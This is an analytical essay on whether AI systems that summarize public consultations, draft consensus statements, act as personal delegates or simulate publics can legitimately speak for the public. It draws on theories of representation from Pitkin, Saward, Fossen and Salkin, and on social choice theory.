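# Legitimacy risks when AI systems summarize or speak for public opinion

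## How AI systems come to speak for the public

Governments ask people what they think through surveys, written consultations, town-hall meetings and panels of residents. Somebody then has to summarize the replies for decision-makers. Officials increasingly give that work to a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can read, summarize and write ordinary language. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that an LLM starts out as a machine for predicting the next word of a text. Developers then train it further or instruct it to do a particular job. Because it does not follow a fixed rule, as a clerk does when tallying votes, an LLM can handle almost any input, but outsiders have trouble checking how it reached its output.

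AI appeals to governments because it saves time. Beth Simone Noveck, who teaches public servants how to consult citizens, writes in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* that AI can often do in hours the sorting and summarizing that once took teams days or weeks. She warns that whoever compresses thousands of comments also decides which of them an institution will ever know about. The problem grows when officials treat the result as the voice of a public rather than a digest of some comments. It then also concerns democratic legitimacy, the rightful standing of a decision or a spokesperson.

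### Three roles for an AI mediator

An AI mediator is any AI system placed between people's views and those who act on them. The most familiar kind summarizes a large set of submissions into themes, counts and a few pages of prose, as the UK government's tool Consult does with replies to official consultations.

Other mediators use a group's opinions to write a consensus statement meant to be acceptable to as many members as possible. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, for instance, writes many candidate statements and selects one by predicting how each member would rank them.

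A mediator can also answer in people's place. An AI delegate does this for one identified person, stating their opinions or casting their vote. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis, studies such delegates, which it calls "digital twins", and extends the idea to lawmakers, using records from the Swiss parliament. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI representatives also carry out the deliberation. A simulated public, by contrast, is a set of AI-generated respondents, none of whom represents an identified person. Political campaigns are one market for simulated publics. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) describes focus groups of hundreds or even thousands of artificial voters, which let a campaign test a message without talking to real ones.

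When an AI system summarizes public submissions, readers who doubt the summary can check it against the originals. A group that dislikes a draft the system has written for it can reject the draft. But if the system simulates the public, the only way to test its answers is to ask real people the same questions, and the simulation was meant to avoid that expense.

### From private views to "the public wants X"

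It takes several steps to get from what individuals think to the claim that "the public wants X", and at each step somebody makes a choice that affects the claim. AI may be involved in any of these steps.

The first choice is whom to ask. Most consultations are open calls, which anyone may answer. According to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, open calls draw the people with the most interest or stake in an issue and so fail to mirror the population. The usual alternative is a citizens' assembly, a body of residents, usually chosen by lot, who study and discuss an issue and make recommendations. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* describes a lottery with two draws. Organisers send invitations to a large random group, often 10,000 to 30,000 people, then draw again from those who accept, balancing the result by gender, age, geography and socio-economic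 differences. People who ignore the invitation are not in the second draw, so this method also relies on volunteers.

Open calls are also vulnerable to automated responses, as a large British case shows. In 2023 the UK government consulted on creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping, and received 118,756 responses. The health department's bot detection marked 90,835 of them, or 76%, as fraudulent. University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore's finding that almost all the automated responses addressed only the question on restricting sales of disposable vapes, and opposed the restrictions. Four in five of the remaining responses supported them. Even a flawless summary of all the responses would therefore have given the minister the wrong majority view. Better summarizing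 cannot fix this error, because it comes from who is counted as a respondent.

The way people are consulted also affects what they can say. Poll results shift with the wording of the question, and a website's layout can matter as much. During the Yellow Vest protests in France in 2019, the government and the protesters each ran an online debate on software from the same firm, Cap Collectif. *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon, 2025), a literature review, compares the two. The government's Grand Débat limited people to four themes and a restrictive questionnaire, and they couldn't debate or see which proposals were popular. The protesters' Vrai Débat opened eight themes, asked for proposals with explanations and sources, and let participants argue, vote and see the rankings. The two archives therefore contain answers to different questions, however an LLM summarizes them.

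It also matters whether people have thought the question over with others. The Alan Turing Institute's *Deliberative Values* quotes a minimal scholarly definition of deliberation as "mutual communication that involves weighing and reflecting on preferences, values, and interests". It gives the example of a council that plans to put electric-car chargers in the areas with the most electric cars. In a quick vote, residents might well approve because chargers seem good for the environment, but after some discussion they may notice that the money would go to neighbourhoods that are already well off. The OECD distinguishes deliberation from "opinion giving", in which people state a view without first having to learn anything or listen to anyone. Most of what governments give AI systems to summarize is opinion giving, and a polished summary can make it look like considered judgment.

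An analyst can then sort the replies by reading each one and assigning it to a category, letting a model propose the categories, or having software map the whole collection statistically. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, reports an experiment in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge ran 63 United Nations texts through four ways of using AI to read documents. They found no technical criterion for preferring one. The choice trades speed and cost against depth and oversight, and they call it a governance decision. The texts were official documents rather than letters from citizens, but the choice is probably no more technical for a less orderly collection.

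The next step is wording the statement, which involves a rule, stated or unstated, about how much each view counts. Tessler and colleagues describe an earlier system that tested a range of such rules, from counting every participant's preference equally to counting only the most dissenting participant's. These two rules can produce different statements from the same opinions. The standard of agreement is also a choice. Many deliberative bodies seek what the OECD calls "rough consensus", a proposal that a large proportion of members can at least live with, which is a weaker claim than saying that people want it.

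The people consulted may or may not get to endorse the wording of a summary. Members of a citizens' assembly can vote on their own recommendations, but in most written consultations nobody goes back to the respondents. A few tools try to let participants check the result. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes one of them, a European product called Dembrane, which people use to record their small-group conversations on their phones. The software produces an analysis while they are still in the room, and they can then challenge and refine it, though people who were not there cannot.

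Last, an official decides what to do with the result, and may do nothing. Colombia's government stated that citizens' comments had "improved" its roadmap for AI policy. But according to *Lost in Translation* (2025), it published the final version six days after the consultation closed, with the draft's structure and content intact and no changes marked. The study judges Australia's industry department more favorably because it matched public concerns to particular measures, including a temporary expert group to design safeguards for AI. Six days is very little time for people to read comments and redraft a policy. A fast enough AI summarizer would make that schedule seem reasonable, even if the comments were no more likely to change the policy.

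### One hundred responses and three true summaries

An invented example shows how much sorting and wording alone can change a summary of public opinion. A minister proposes to ban wood-burning stoves in cities, and 100 people respond. Fifty-two support the ban and 30 oppose it. Ten would support it with an exemption for homes that have no other heating. The remaining eight say the ministry has asked the wrong question, because the dirty air in their streets comes from traffic.

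An LLM told to report the overall direction of opinion might write:

> Of the 100 respondents, 62 support a ban in some form, more than twice the number who oppose it.

The minister who reads this sends the bill to parliament as drafted. Told to look for political risks, the same system might produce something else:

> Nearly half of respondents did not support the ban as proposed. Thirty opposed it outright, and others objected to its terms or to the consultation itself.

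Now the minister shelves the bill. And if the instruction was to find ways of improving the proposal:

> A majority support the ban as it stands. Ten respondents would support it if it exempted homes that have no other heating. No one proposed any other amendment.

This time the minister rewrites the bill and carries on.

None of the three summaries contains a false sentence. They differ mainly in how they treat the ten conditional supporters. The first adds them to the 52 supporters for a majority of 62, while the second adds them to the 30 opponents and the eight objectors for a dissent of 48. The eight objectors are represented worst, because the first and third summaries omit them and the second mentions only a complaint about "the consultation itself", leaving out what they said about traffic. Their coverage, meaning the degree to which a reader can find a given person's opinion in the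 text, is close to zero in all three. Knowing what they said, the minister could have made a fourth decision, to start again with a different question.

Checking each sentence against the responses would not catch any of this. It would catch a related error, the claim that an exemption "would raise support to 62", because nobody asked the 52 who backed the ban whether they would still back it with an exemption.

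Going from "52 of 100 respondents support the ban" to "the public supports the ban" also requires a guess about people who never replied. Even if the ministry had drawn the 100 at random from the whole population and all of them had replied, the usual 95% margin of error on 52% would be 1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 100), or about 10 percentage points. True support could plausibly lie anywhere from 42% to 62%, so the data would not establish a majority. An open call is weaker evidence still, because the respondents selected themselves and the formula does not apply.

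### What would make the claim rightful

Whether a minister is entitled to say "the public wants this" is a separate question from whether people will accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two concepts of legitimacy. Under the descriptive concept, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate if the people under it believe it is. Under the normative concept, it must meet some standard of justification, whatever people believe. It is best to use *legitimacy* for the normative concept and *perceived legitimacy* for the descriptive one.

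Perceived and actual legitimacy can easily differ. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), a study of how participants judged collective decision processes, some people's trust depended on whether they could see how the decision came about. One participant's trust depended on the outcome: "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". High trust in an AI summary, as measured by a survey, may reflect either attitude, and only the first has much to do with how the process worked. Beliefs still matter on some normative accounts. The political theorist David Beetham held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is a stricter condition than people believing it is legitimate.

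Political scientists usually consider three standards of justification, which Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, connects to Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of, by and for the people. Input legitimacy concerns whether citizens took part and whether government responded to them. Output legitimacy concerns how good the result is for them. Schmidt adds throughput legitimacy, or government *with* the people, which concerns the quality of the process in between. It covers whether the process is open and inclusive, whether outsiders can see into it, and whether those who run it must answer for it.

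An AI mediator works mostly in the stage between public participation and results, which limits what even a good one can achieve. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, note that scholars often let good results offset thin participation, or the other way round, but that no quality of process can replace either. A bad process, however, can cast doubt on both. Even a scrupulous summary therefore cannot make up for hardly anyone having heard about the consultation. A careless or opaque summary can also discredit a consultation that thousands answered in good faith.

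The simulated public is the hardest case because nobody took part. In a Pew Research Center study, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) found that synthetic surveys estimated the American public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Even if later systems removed those errors, people could still disagree about whether a simulated public is legitimate. Someone who thinks legitimacy depends only on results could accept one wherever it led to better policy, but someone who thinks people must have had a say would still object, because even a perfect prediction of a citizen's answer is not an answer the citizen gave.

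Most uses of AI in consultation are less extreme. A tally of 100 replies about stoves helps a minister without claiming to represent anyone who did not reply. But if someone reads that tally out in parliament as what the country wants, they are claiming that millions of people support a bill, even though the wording of the summary may be the same. When does a useful summary become a claim to speak for people, and what goes wrong when it does?

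## Political theory: what entitles anyone to speak for others

Most of the modern argument among political theorists about when one person may speak for another starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Pitkin takes representing to mean making present again something that is absent, and she studied how people ordinarily use the word to find out what that could mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists four views of representation in her book. One of them has two parts, authorization and accountability, so in practice there are five things to check.

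### Pitkin's five tests

Authorization is an act by which people give someone the right to speak or act for them, and the usual example is an election. On this view, a representative's legitimacy depends only on whether they hold the position rightly, not on how well they then behave. An AI summary of a consultation normally lacks authorization, because the respondents sent their opinions to a ministry and the ministry chose the summarizer. A group can authorize a consensus statement by voting to adopt it, though the members then authorize the text and not the system that wrote it. An AI delegate is the easiest to authorize, since one identified person can switch it on and decide which questions it may answer, but it is authorized only if that person has actually done so. The digital twins of lawmakers in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* are based on public records, so they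 can be built without permission from the lawmakers, let alone the voters.

Accountability applies after a representative has acted. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, separates two meanings of the word: representatives explain what they did and why, or people can punish them for it. An LLM will produce an explanation of any length on request, but it is hard to tell whether that explanation is true. The threat of losing office is supposed to give a politician a reason to behave, whereas cancelling a software contract puts pressure on the vendor, if on anyone. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list seven ways of holding international bodies to account, including law, markets, funding and reputation. Several of these would put pressure on a firm that sells summarizing tools, but mostly through its customer, the ministry, and hardly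 at all through the people who answered the consultation.

Mansbridge distrusts punishment because it often doesn't work. She would rather people choose representatives who already share their goals, then keep talking with them about whether their goals still match. Testing a summarizer on old consultations before adopting it is roughly equivalent to choosing such a representative. The continuing conversation is harder to reproduce, and of the three kinds of AI mediator, only the AI delegate comes close. It speaks for one person, who can question and overrule it if they find out what it has said in their name.

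Representatives can also resemble the people they represent. Theorists call this descriptive representation and judge it by its accuracy. The AI summary does best on this test. If it gives the size of all four groups of respondents in the stove consultation, it reflects the 100 replies well, though not the country. A consensus statement reflects its members poorly by design, because it keeps what they share and drops what they dispute. Experiments can test how closely an AI delegate matches its owner's opinions. Pitkin thought that likeness left "no room for representation as accountability", and a representative who merely resembles people does not have to answer to them.

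Symbols represent in yet another way. A flag stands for a country because people accept that it does, so the test is acceptance, now called perceived legitimacy. A consensus statement could pass if its authors became attached to it. A summary could pass on the prestige of a system that had read 100,000 letters, even if it had read them badly. An AI delegate needs to be accepted only by its owner and whoever receives its votes. Because an inaccurate summary can pass this test so easily, passing it should not count for much after failing the other tests.

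Pitkin prefers the fifth view, on which a representative promotes people's interests and stays responsive to what they want. The represented must be capable of judgment and must not object to what the representative does in their name. The representative need not consult their wishes at every step, but those wishes "must be potentially there and potentially relevant". An AI summary affects people's interests through what it includes. Anyone acting for the eight traffic objectors would have put traffic in the summary, whatever the minister had asked for. A ministry could instruct an LLM to do the same, and it might do so reliably, but the respondents would still have no chance to object before the minister acted. A consensus statement is responsive if members can criticize drafts, but wording that everybody can accept may be too vague to help any of them much. An AI delegate meets Pitkin's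 standard if its owner can follow what it does and if what it does is good for her.

In the same book's chapter *Political Representation*, Pitkin argues that representation in politics is a feature of the whole system, not of an individual. If so, it is a mistake to ask whether a piece of software represents people by itself. A summary that fails most of these tests could still be useful in a system where respondents see a draft, the minister receives their objections along with it, and the minister faces an election.

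### Following wishes or using judgment

When people's wishes conflict with their interests, a representative has to choose which to follow. A delegate, in the traditional sense, carries out the wishes of the people he represents, while a trustee does what he thinks best for them. An AI delegate may do either, despite the name. Edmund Burke gave the classic statement of the trustee model in his 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol: "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment." Pitkin explains that Burke could say this because he believed interests exist objectively, unattached to any particular person, so someone wise enough could discover them without following anyone's opinion.

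Most people would expect an AI summary to behave like a delegate and pass on what the respondents wrote. But a small change in the instructions can alter this. If an official tells an LLM to "identify respondents' underlying concerns", the system will start reporting what people meant, or what they would have said had they thought about it longer. This practice has a respectable defence. *A Public Conception of Political Authority* argues that faithful representation sometimes requires interpreting citizens in the light of their whole worldview, and may lead to decisions they would not have chosen. The same account implies that citizens may bear responsibility for such decisions because the worldview behind them is theirs, which is a heavy burden to place on someone who only filled in a web form.

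One of Pitkin's examples poses a problem for the idea of a digital twin. A man attends a financial conference on behalf of Jones, who is bad with numbers. When he has to make a decision, he asks himself what Jones would do. Jones would obviously panic and probably get it wrong, and a perfectly accurate twin of Jones would do the same. But surely Jones wanted somebody to do what he would want done, or else what was good for him, and imitating him achieves neither. So even if an AI delegate predicted all of its owner's answers correctly, that would not show that it was representing her well.

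The problem is worse on questions a person has never considered. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes AI agents that could ascertain people's views, extrapolate their political preferences and advocate for them. Suppose a woman has told her agent what she thinks about taxes and schools, and it must now vote on a dam. Without instructions about dams, it has to guess her view from her other opinions. The agent is in effect a trustee, though she may think of it as a messenger. One moderate position that Pitkin sets out would help. It allows a representative some discretion but requires consulting constituents before doing anything new or controversial. An AI delegate could follow that rule by asking or abstaining, but it would keep interrupting her, which is mainly what people want such an agent to avoid.

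Andrew Rehfeld thinks the old contrast between delegates and trustees fails to separate whose good a representative aims at, whose judgment it relies on, and how far the prospect of sanctions influences it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on his scheme one representative can be a delegate in some respects and a trustee in others. This fits the dam case well. The AI delegate may aim only at its owner's good and stop the moment she objects, but her control over it doesn't turn its guesses about the dam into her opinion.

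### Who says that the public supports the measure?

The delegate and trustee models both assume that there are people with wishes or interests for a representative to find. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, objects that this takes the represented for granted. He treats representation as a claim that some people make and others accept, ignore or dispute. Candidates for office make such claims, as do charities, protesters and rock stars. Each claim has five parts: a maker offers an audience a subject that stands for an object, which is related to a referent.

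To illustrate these terms, suppose the ministry's AI-written report on the stove consultation contains the sentence "the public supports the measure".

| Part | What it is | In the stove report |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Whoever puts the claim forward | The ministry, which gave the instructions and published the result |
| Subject | What the maker presents as standing for others | The report and its tally of replies |
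| Object | The represented, as the claim portrays them | "The public", a single body with one opinion |
| Referent | The people themselves, however anyone portrays them | Everyone living in the country, most of whom never replied |
| Audience | Those who receive the claim | The minister, parliament, the press and the residents |

Readers of the report will have most trouble identifying the maker of the claim. An LLM produced the words, an official wrote the instruction, a firm trained the system, and somebody in the minister's office decided to publish. If a journalist asks who says that the public supports the ban, the official, the firm and the minister's office can each point to someone else. A label such as "summary generated by AI" makes this worse, because it suggests that the finding came straight from the data. Saward advises paying special attention when people try to hide that they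 have constructed the constituency they speak of. Using an LLM can hide this even when nobody intends to. A sensible rule would be to treat whoever publishes the claim as its maker, just as we hold a minister responsible for a speech that somebody else drafted.

A hidden maker matters because people can contest a claim effectively only if there is someone to answer them. Saward calls such contests "reading back", and his example is a constituent who asks, "who are you to tell me what I want?" Politicians face this test at elections. In the 2005 British general election, the Conservative leader, Michael Howard, portrayed the British as deeply concerned about immigration, and the vote did not substantially bear him out. Consultation reports are not put to a vote. Saward also suggests that people tend to leave representative claims implicit where the form is familiar. Official summaries of responses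 are familiar documents, so readers may not notice that they make such claims.

It is debatable whether "the public supports the measure" is a claim to represent anyone. Saward would count it as one, because his definition covers claims to know what is in people's interests. Fossen (2019), in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, thinks "represent" has two senses. A lawyer represents her client before the court, which is a relation between two people. In her closing statement she also represents him *as* an innocent bystander, which is a relation among three things: the statement, the client, and what the statement portrays him as. None of Saward's five parts covers the third, so Fossen adds a sixth, the "characterization". In the stove report, the characterization is "supporters of the measure".

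Fossen distinguishes portraying a group from claiming to act for it, so someone who says what a group wants has not yet claimed to represent it. A report that describes residents as supporters of a bill only portrays them. A minister who introduces the bill in the public's name claims to act for them. The portrayal needs evidence that it is accurate, so a better summarizer can improve it. But the minister's claim needs authorization, or some convincing substitute, which a better summarizer can't provide.

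### Can a summary create the group it describes?

Saward is the leading figure in what theorists call the constructivist turn. Constructivists hold that representing a group helps form its identity, interests and preferences. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu went further, writing that it is more or less true that "the spokesperson ... creates the group".

Software that sorts letters can create a political group. Suppose a program puts 900 letters in one cluster, an official labels the cluster "rural motorists", and the next year the ministry invites rural motorists to send someone to a meeting. They were not a political group before, but now they have a representative. Salkin (2024), in *Speaking for Others*, a book about unelected spokespersons, distinguishes two ways this can happen. Some people share a real interest without knowing it, as gig workers may, and a good spokesperson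 makes them aware of it. Other groups exist only because outsiders lump people together, such as people who "look Muslim". A cluster could be of either sort. The eight traffic objectors had perhaps never met, but they shared a complaint about their streets, whereas the rural motorists may share only a vocabulary that the program found similar.

A serious objection to constructivism is that if representatives shape what people want, then what people want can't serve as an independent check on representatives, and it becomes hard to say what would count as misrepresenting them. Critics therefore call the theory a "normative dead end". A ministry that accepted the theory could answer every complaint about its summary of public opinion by saying that the public had no opinion until the summary gave it one.

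Constructivists have mostly replied by judging the conditions in which people make claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lisa Disch would have theorists ask who is more likely to make claims, how those claims become public, and what chances the people concerned have to respond. Saward's later work has a similar test, in which a claim is provisionally acceptable if there is evidence that the appropriate constituency accepts it under reasonable conditions of judgment. Most AI summaries of consultations would do poorly on these tests, since respondents seldom see them before officials use them. However, these tests apply to the process, and a person whose letter was summarized as saying the opposite can object more simply that the summary is wrong.

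Fossen shows why even a constructivist can hear that complaint. Two portrayals can conflict only if they are portrayals of the same thing, so anyone who describes the residents as supporters must have some other way of picking out the residents. He concludes that a constructivist can keep Pitkin's demand for responsiveness. In a consultation there is something firmer to hold on to, because the replies existed before the summary did. The ministry may partly create "the public" that appears in its report. If it says that ten people gave unconditional support when they asked for an exemption, it has made a mistake, and anyone with access to the replies can prove it. Constructivism is therefore much more of a threat to statements about the public at large than to reports on a fixed set of letters. (Whether a public has a collective will to get wrong is a separate dispute.)

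### Speaking for minorities

A bad summary does most harm to people who have few other ways of being heard, and the writer's good intentions may not prevent it. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Alcoff (1991) asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. Alcoff argues that the speaker helps construct these people's position rather than just discovering what they are truly like and reporting it. Others then come to see them in the terms the speaker chose. Some feminists have concluded that they should speak only for themselves and work for conditions in which others can speak too. A ministry with 100,000 letters to summarize cannot speak only for itself, but it can quote members of a small group in their own words and say how many of them wrote, instead of having an LLM paraphrase them in everyone else's vocabulary.

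Even a flawless AI summary of public opinion might not be enough to represent excluded groups. Anne Phillips, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives four reasons why members of these groups should themselves be present where decisions are made: they serve as role models, their presence partly compensates for past injustice, they raise interests that others have overlooked, and they strengthen democratic institutions by bringing more people into politics. An AI summary could help with the overlooked interests, and may even find some that an official might miss. It can do almost nothing about the other three, because those depend on who holds a seat, not on what information decision-makers receive.

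Mansbridge is more cautious and thinks presence is valuable only in certain circumstances. One is a history of mistrust, which keeps people from speaking frankly to an outsider. Another is what she calls uncrystallized interests, where the members of a group haven't yet worked out what they want. An AI summary is weakest in this second case, because it has only what people managed to write down. If one of the traffic objectors were at the meeting where the minister decides to exempt homes without other heating, she could ask whether anyone had measured the air beside the main road, a question that was in nobody's letter. Iris Marion Young would say the objector had brought a perspective. Young distinguishes perspectives from opinions and interests, and thinks they show in the kinds of questions people ask. A consultation that puts the ministry's questions to everyone collects very few perspectives.

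A report may also take the place of the people it describes. Salkin calls this displacement, and gives the example of Bono, the Irish singer who has spoken for Africans on HIV and AIDS. The journalist George Monbiot complained that because world leaders saw Bono as the representative of the poor, they did not invite the poor to speak. Similarly, a busy department with a cheap and accurate AI account of what disabled people think might not invite them to speak, and the account's accuracy would make this practice harder to criticize.

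Belonging to a group does not guarantee representing it faithfully either. Pitkin thought people should choose representatives for what they do, not what they look like. Young defends group representation but warns that a Latino representative may end up speaking for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. Salkin takes an example from the historian Barbara Ransby, in which leaders belonged to the group they represented but still served a large part of it badly. The founders of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the American civil rights organization, were mainly concerned with voting and dignified treatment in public places, while many Black southerners were destitute sharecroppers who could barely afford a bus fare, even after the buses were desegregated.

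Salkin also makes an argument that limits the case against machines. People often hold that only someone with first-hand experience of a group can understand it. Taken strictly, this would mean that nobody could explain the group to outsiders, who lack that experience, so a human member would be no better placed to do so than an LLM. Defenders of presence therefore have to make the weaker claim that experience helps. Salkin adds that an outsider should sometimes do the talking, for example if speaking publicly would expose members of the group to serious harm. Undocumented migrants who want to comment on a housing policy might well prefer an anonymous AI summary to a place at a public meeting. For groups that could safely attend, the arguments for presence still allow many uses of AI summaries, but not as a reason to stop inviting people.

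### Four hard cases

Few people find it illegitimate for an unelected polling firm to report what the country thinks. Fossen's distinction explains this, because the firm portrays the public but does not claim to act for it. We judge the firm almost entirely on whether its sample was sound. But it doesn't entirely control how others treat its work. Salkin argues that audiences create informal representatives by treating them as such, for instance by relying on them to learn what a group wants or inviting them to stand in for it. Townsend and Lupin point out that some people are treated as spokespersons even though neither they nor the group accept this, and even after they have repeatedly denied the role. An AI summary can acquire the role in the same way if a minister stops consulting anyone else, and an honest disclaimer on the first page might not prevent it.

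A rapporteur, the person hired by organisers to write up a meeting, also portrays others without claiming to lead them. Participants rarely choose the rapporteur, but they put up with the arrangement because they know who it is and can object afterwards if the report misstates what they agreed. A competent rapporteur will then either change the text or explain why not. An AI summarizer could do most of this work under a named official who has read enough of the replies to defend the result. If the official merely forwards the summary, participants have nobody who can defend or correct it. It also matters whether the rapporteur works for a citizens' assembly and answers to its members, or works for a ministry and answers to the ministry, even if the report would be the same.

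Self-appointed campaigners have a weaker formal claim to speak for others, since they have no election, no contract and often no members to consult. Salkin still thinks such informal representation has real value, and she counts Greta Thunberg, who spoke for her generation at the United Nations, as an example. Campaigners can take up causes that elected politicians avoid, as the British documentary maker Louis Theroux did when he gave a hearing to sex offenders detained indefinitely in a Californian hospital. In return, Salkin asks informal representatives to consult the group, work openly, welcome criticism and tolerate dissent. She also puts duties on audiences. Before treating someone as a group's voice, an audience should have concluded that the person knows enough, is willing, and has or would have the group's authorization, and should have resolved any standing reason against doing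 so. An LLM may well know enough, but it is unclear what its willingness would amount to, and someone would have to ask the group about the other two conditions.

Any number of campaigners can speak for the same group, and they contradict one another in public. Salkin regards this competition as one of the strengths of informal representation. But a ministry normally publishes only one summary of a consultation, under the state's name, and anyone producing a rival summary needs access to the replies and the means to process them. Society's tolerance of campaigners therefore doesn't imply that it should tolerate an unauthorized AI summary. Publishing the replies, with personal details removed, would make the summary's position much more like a campaigner's.

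The last case is an AI draft that the participants voted to adopt. It has stronger authorization than the other three. Objecting that a machine chose the words seems pedantic, since legislators often vote on texts they did not write. American lobbyists have drafted bills word for word, including one to roll back the financial reforms of 2010. A vote makes such a text the legislature's own, but people are still entitled to ask who decided what it would say. The same is true of the AI draft. Members who had ten minutes to accept or reject a single draft have authorized much less than members who could amend it or who saw the drafts the system discarded. Two of Rymon's conditions for AI to strengthen representation apply here: people should explicitly authorize a system's objectives, and transparency should extend to its design. A group could meet the first by voting on the drafting instructions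 before it sees any draft.

The size of the vote must be reported with the text. If 60 of 100 members adopt a statement, the other 40 have agreed at most to the procedure, so "the group believes" misdescribes them. The vote alone also doesn't entitle the group to speak for anyone outside it. The members of the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly were lay people, not elected politicians, but they had some standing to think on behalf of others because they had the public task of assessing and designing an electoral system for the province. A hundred volunteers who try out a drafting tool one evening have no such task. They may truthfully publish the result as their own recommendation, but they would need a mandate from people who were not there to publish it as the public's.

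## Political theory: what authority an AI account of public opinion can have

A minister could accept that nobody authorized an AI summary to speak for the public and still feel bound to act on it, because it might be the best evidence she has of what people want. The argument for giving such a text some authority has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Government decisions should answer to what the people want.
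2. AI can state what the people want more fully than polls or public hearings can.
3. Therefore an AI statement of what the people want has a claim on those who decide.

This claim might mean that the minister must read the statement, publicly explain any departure from it, or carry it out. Hardly anyone would object to a duty to read it, but a duty to carry it out would give the software something like the position of a legislature.

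### Do governments have to do what people want?

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that elections express no popular will about policy. Voters choose only which of several competitors will make the decisions. The political theorist Bernard Manin sees somewhat more popular influence in real institutions. In *The Principles of Representative Government* (1997), he points out that no representative government since the end of the eighteenth century has made voters' instructions legally binding, and none has for long let voters dismiss representatives at will. In 1789, some members of the first United States Congress wanted to add a right to instruct representatives to what became the First Amendment. James Madison answered that free speech, a free press and the right to petition already let people make their wishes known, and the proposal failed. Manin concludes that representatives need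 not act on the people's wishes but cannot ignore them.

A radical democrat may reply that this is a defect, and that the founders of modern governments rejected a workable way of keeping politicians in line with voters, so their choice should not limit what we do with AI. Manin himself thinks that recall at any time was practicable, and the Paris Commune adopted it in 1871. But people recall a representative by voting, so this is a good argument for more votes and a weak one for obeying a summary. The first premise therefore supports only the fairly modest claim that officials should take account of what people want and answer for it when they do something else.

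### Is there a public will to report?

The case for using AI to gauge public opinion starts with the faults of existing methods. Polls offer a fixed list of answers, hearings favour people with free time and confidence, and citizens' assemblies typically have only 50 to 200 members. Good consultation can also be very slow. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and advocates helped to redesign the algorithm that allocates kidneys for transplant. The new version weighs ten variables and won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. AI has also made it easy to produce comments in bulk, and Schneier on Security's *AI as Sensemaking for Public Comments* argues that the United States will need AI to digest and interpret them. An LLM can process more of what people write in their own words than any team of officials could read.

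Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, accept much of this, but they deny that there is a collective will waiting for a better instrument to record it. In their view no such will exists apart from the procedures that express it. Their first reason comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Here is their example with the proposed stove ban put in. Seven people rank three options:

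| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Full ban | Ban with exemption | No ban |
| 2 | Ban with exemption | No ban | Full ban |
| 1 | No ban | Ban with exemption | Full ban |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the full ban wins with four of the seven. Another common rule, the Borda count, gives two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a third. The full ban then gets 4 × 2 = 8 points, and the ban with an exemption gets (4 × 1) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 9, so the exemption wins. Both rules are defensible, the first because it follows the majority and the second because it favours an option that nobody put last. An LLM that writes "people want a full ban" has in effect applied the first rule, probably without anyone having told it to.

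Revel and Pénigaud add that people's preferences depend on how they are asked. A secret ballot protects voters from intimidation, while a public one makes them answer for their choice. The two can give different results, and it is hard to say which is the real will of the people. Theorists also disagree about what a general will would be. Jean-Jacques Rousseau used the phrase both for the outcome of a majority vote under certain conditions and for what each citizen would decide after due reflection, which may differ.

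Revel and Pénigaud allow that an account of the public can be wrong, although indeterminacy, like constructivism, might seem to rule this out. They ask for "reasonable representations", which interpret what people want but must respond to real changes in their views. The indeterminacy also comes in degrees. If all seven people had put the full ban first, it would have won under both rules. A ministry could apply several defensible rules to the same replies and publish only the findings that hold under all of them. An AI summary could still include many findings, but not "the people want X" on a question that closely divides them.

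Revel and Pénigaud judge accounts of public opinion by two criteria. The *mirror criterion* requires that citizens can recognize themselves in the account, because a people needs a picture of itself to govern itself, and individuals must be seen, and feel seen, before they consent to power. Simulated publics have trouble making people feel seen. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *AI use needs a cautionary pause* observes that people who learn that a model predicted their views may reasonably wonder whether anyone heard them. The *reflective criterion* requires that people have considered their own wishes alongside the conflicting values of others. Ordinary polls meet the first criterion but not the second, since they collect whatever opinions people have ready.

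To meet both, Revel and Pénigaud propose a tool they call an AI Reflector. An LLM would ask each person an open question, then offer facts, testimony and counterarguments while they worked out their answer. Afterwards it would synthesize everybody's answers, including the disagreements nobody could resolve.

The two criteria conflict, though. After a thousand people have each spent half an hour arguing with an LLM, their views differ somewhat from their neighbours', so the neighbours may not recognize their own views in the result. The political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls, which question a sample of citizens before and after they discuss an issue, have the same problem, because they estimate what the public would think if it had studied the issue rather than what it thinks now. An LLM that supplies the counterarguments could also push people towards a conclusion. Revel and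 Pénigaud worry about this and want laboratory experiments in which professional facilitators help judge how much pressure the system exerts.

An AI system may well give a fuller account of people's opinions than a poll does, but that doesn't make the account *the* will of the people. The argument for the account's authority depends on it being that, or something close to it.

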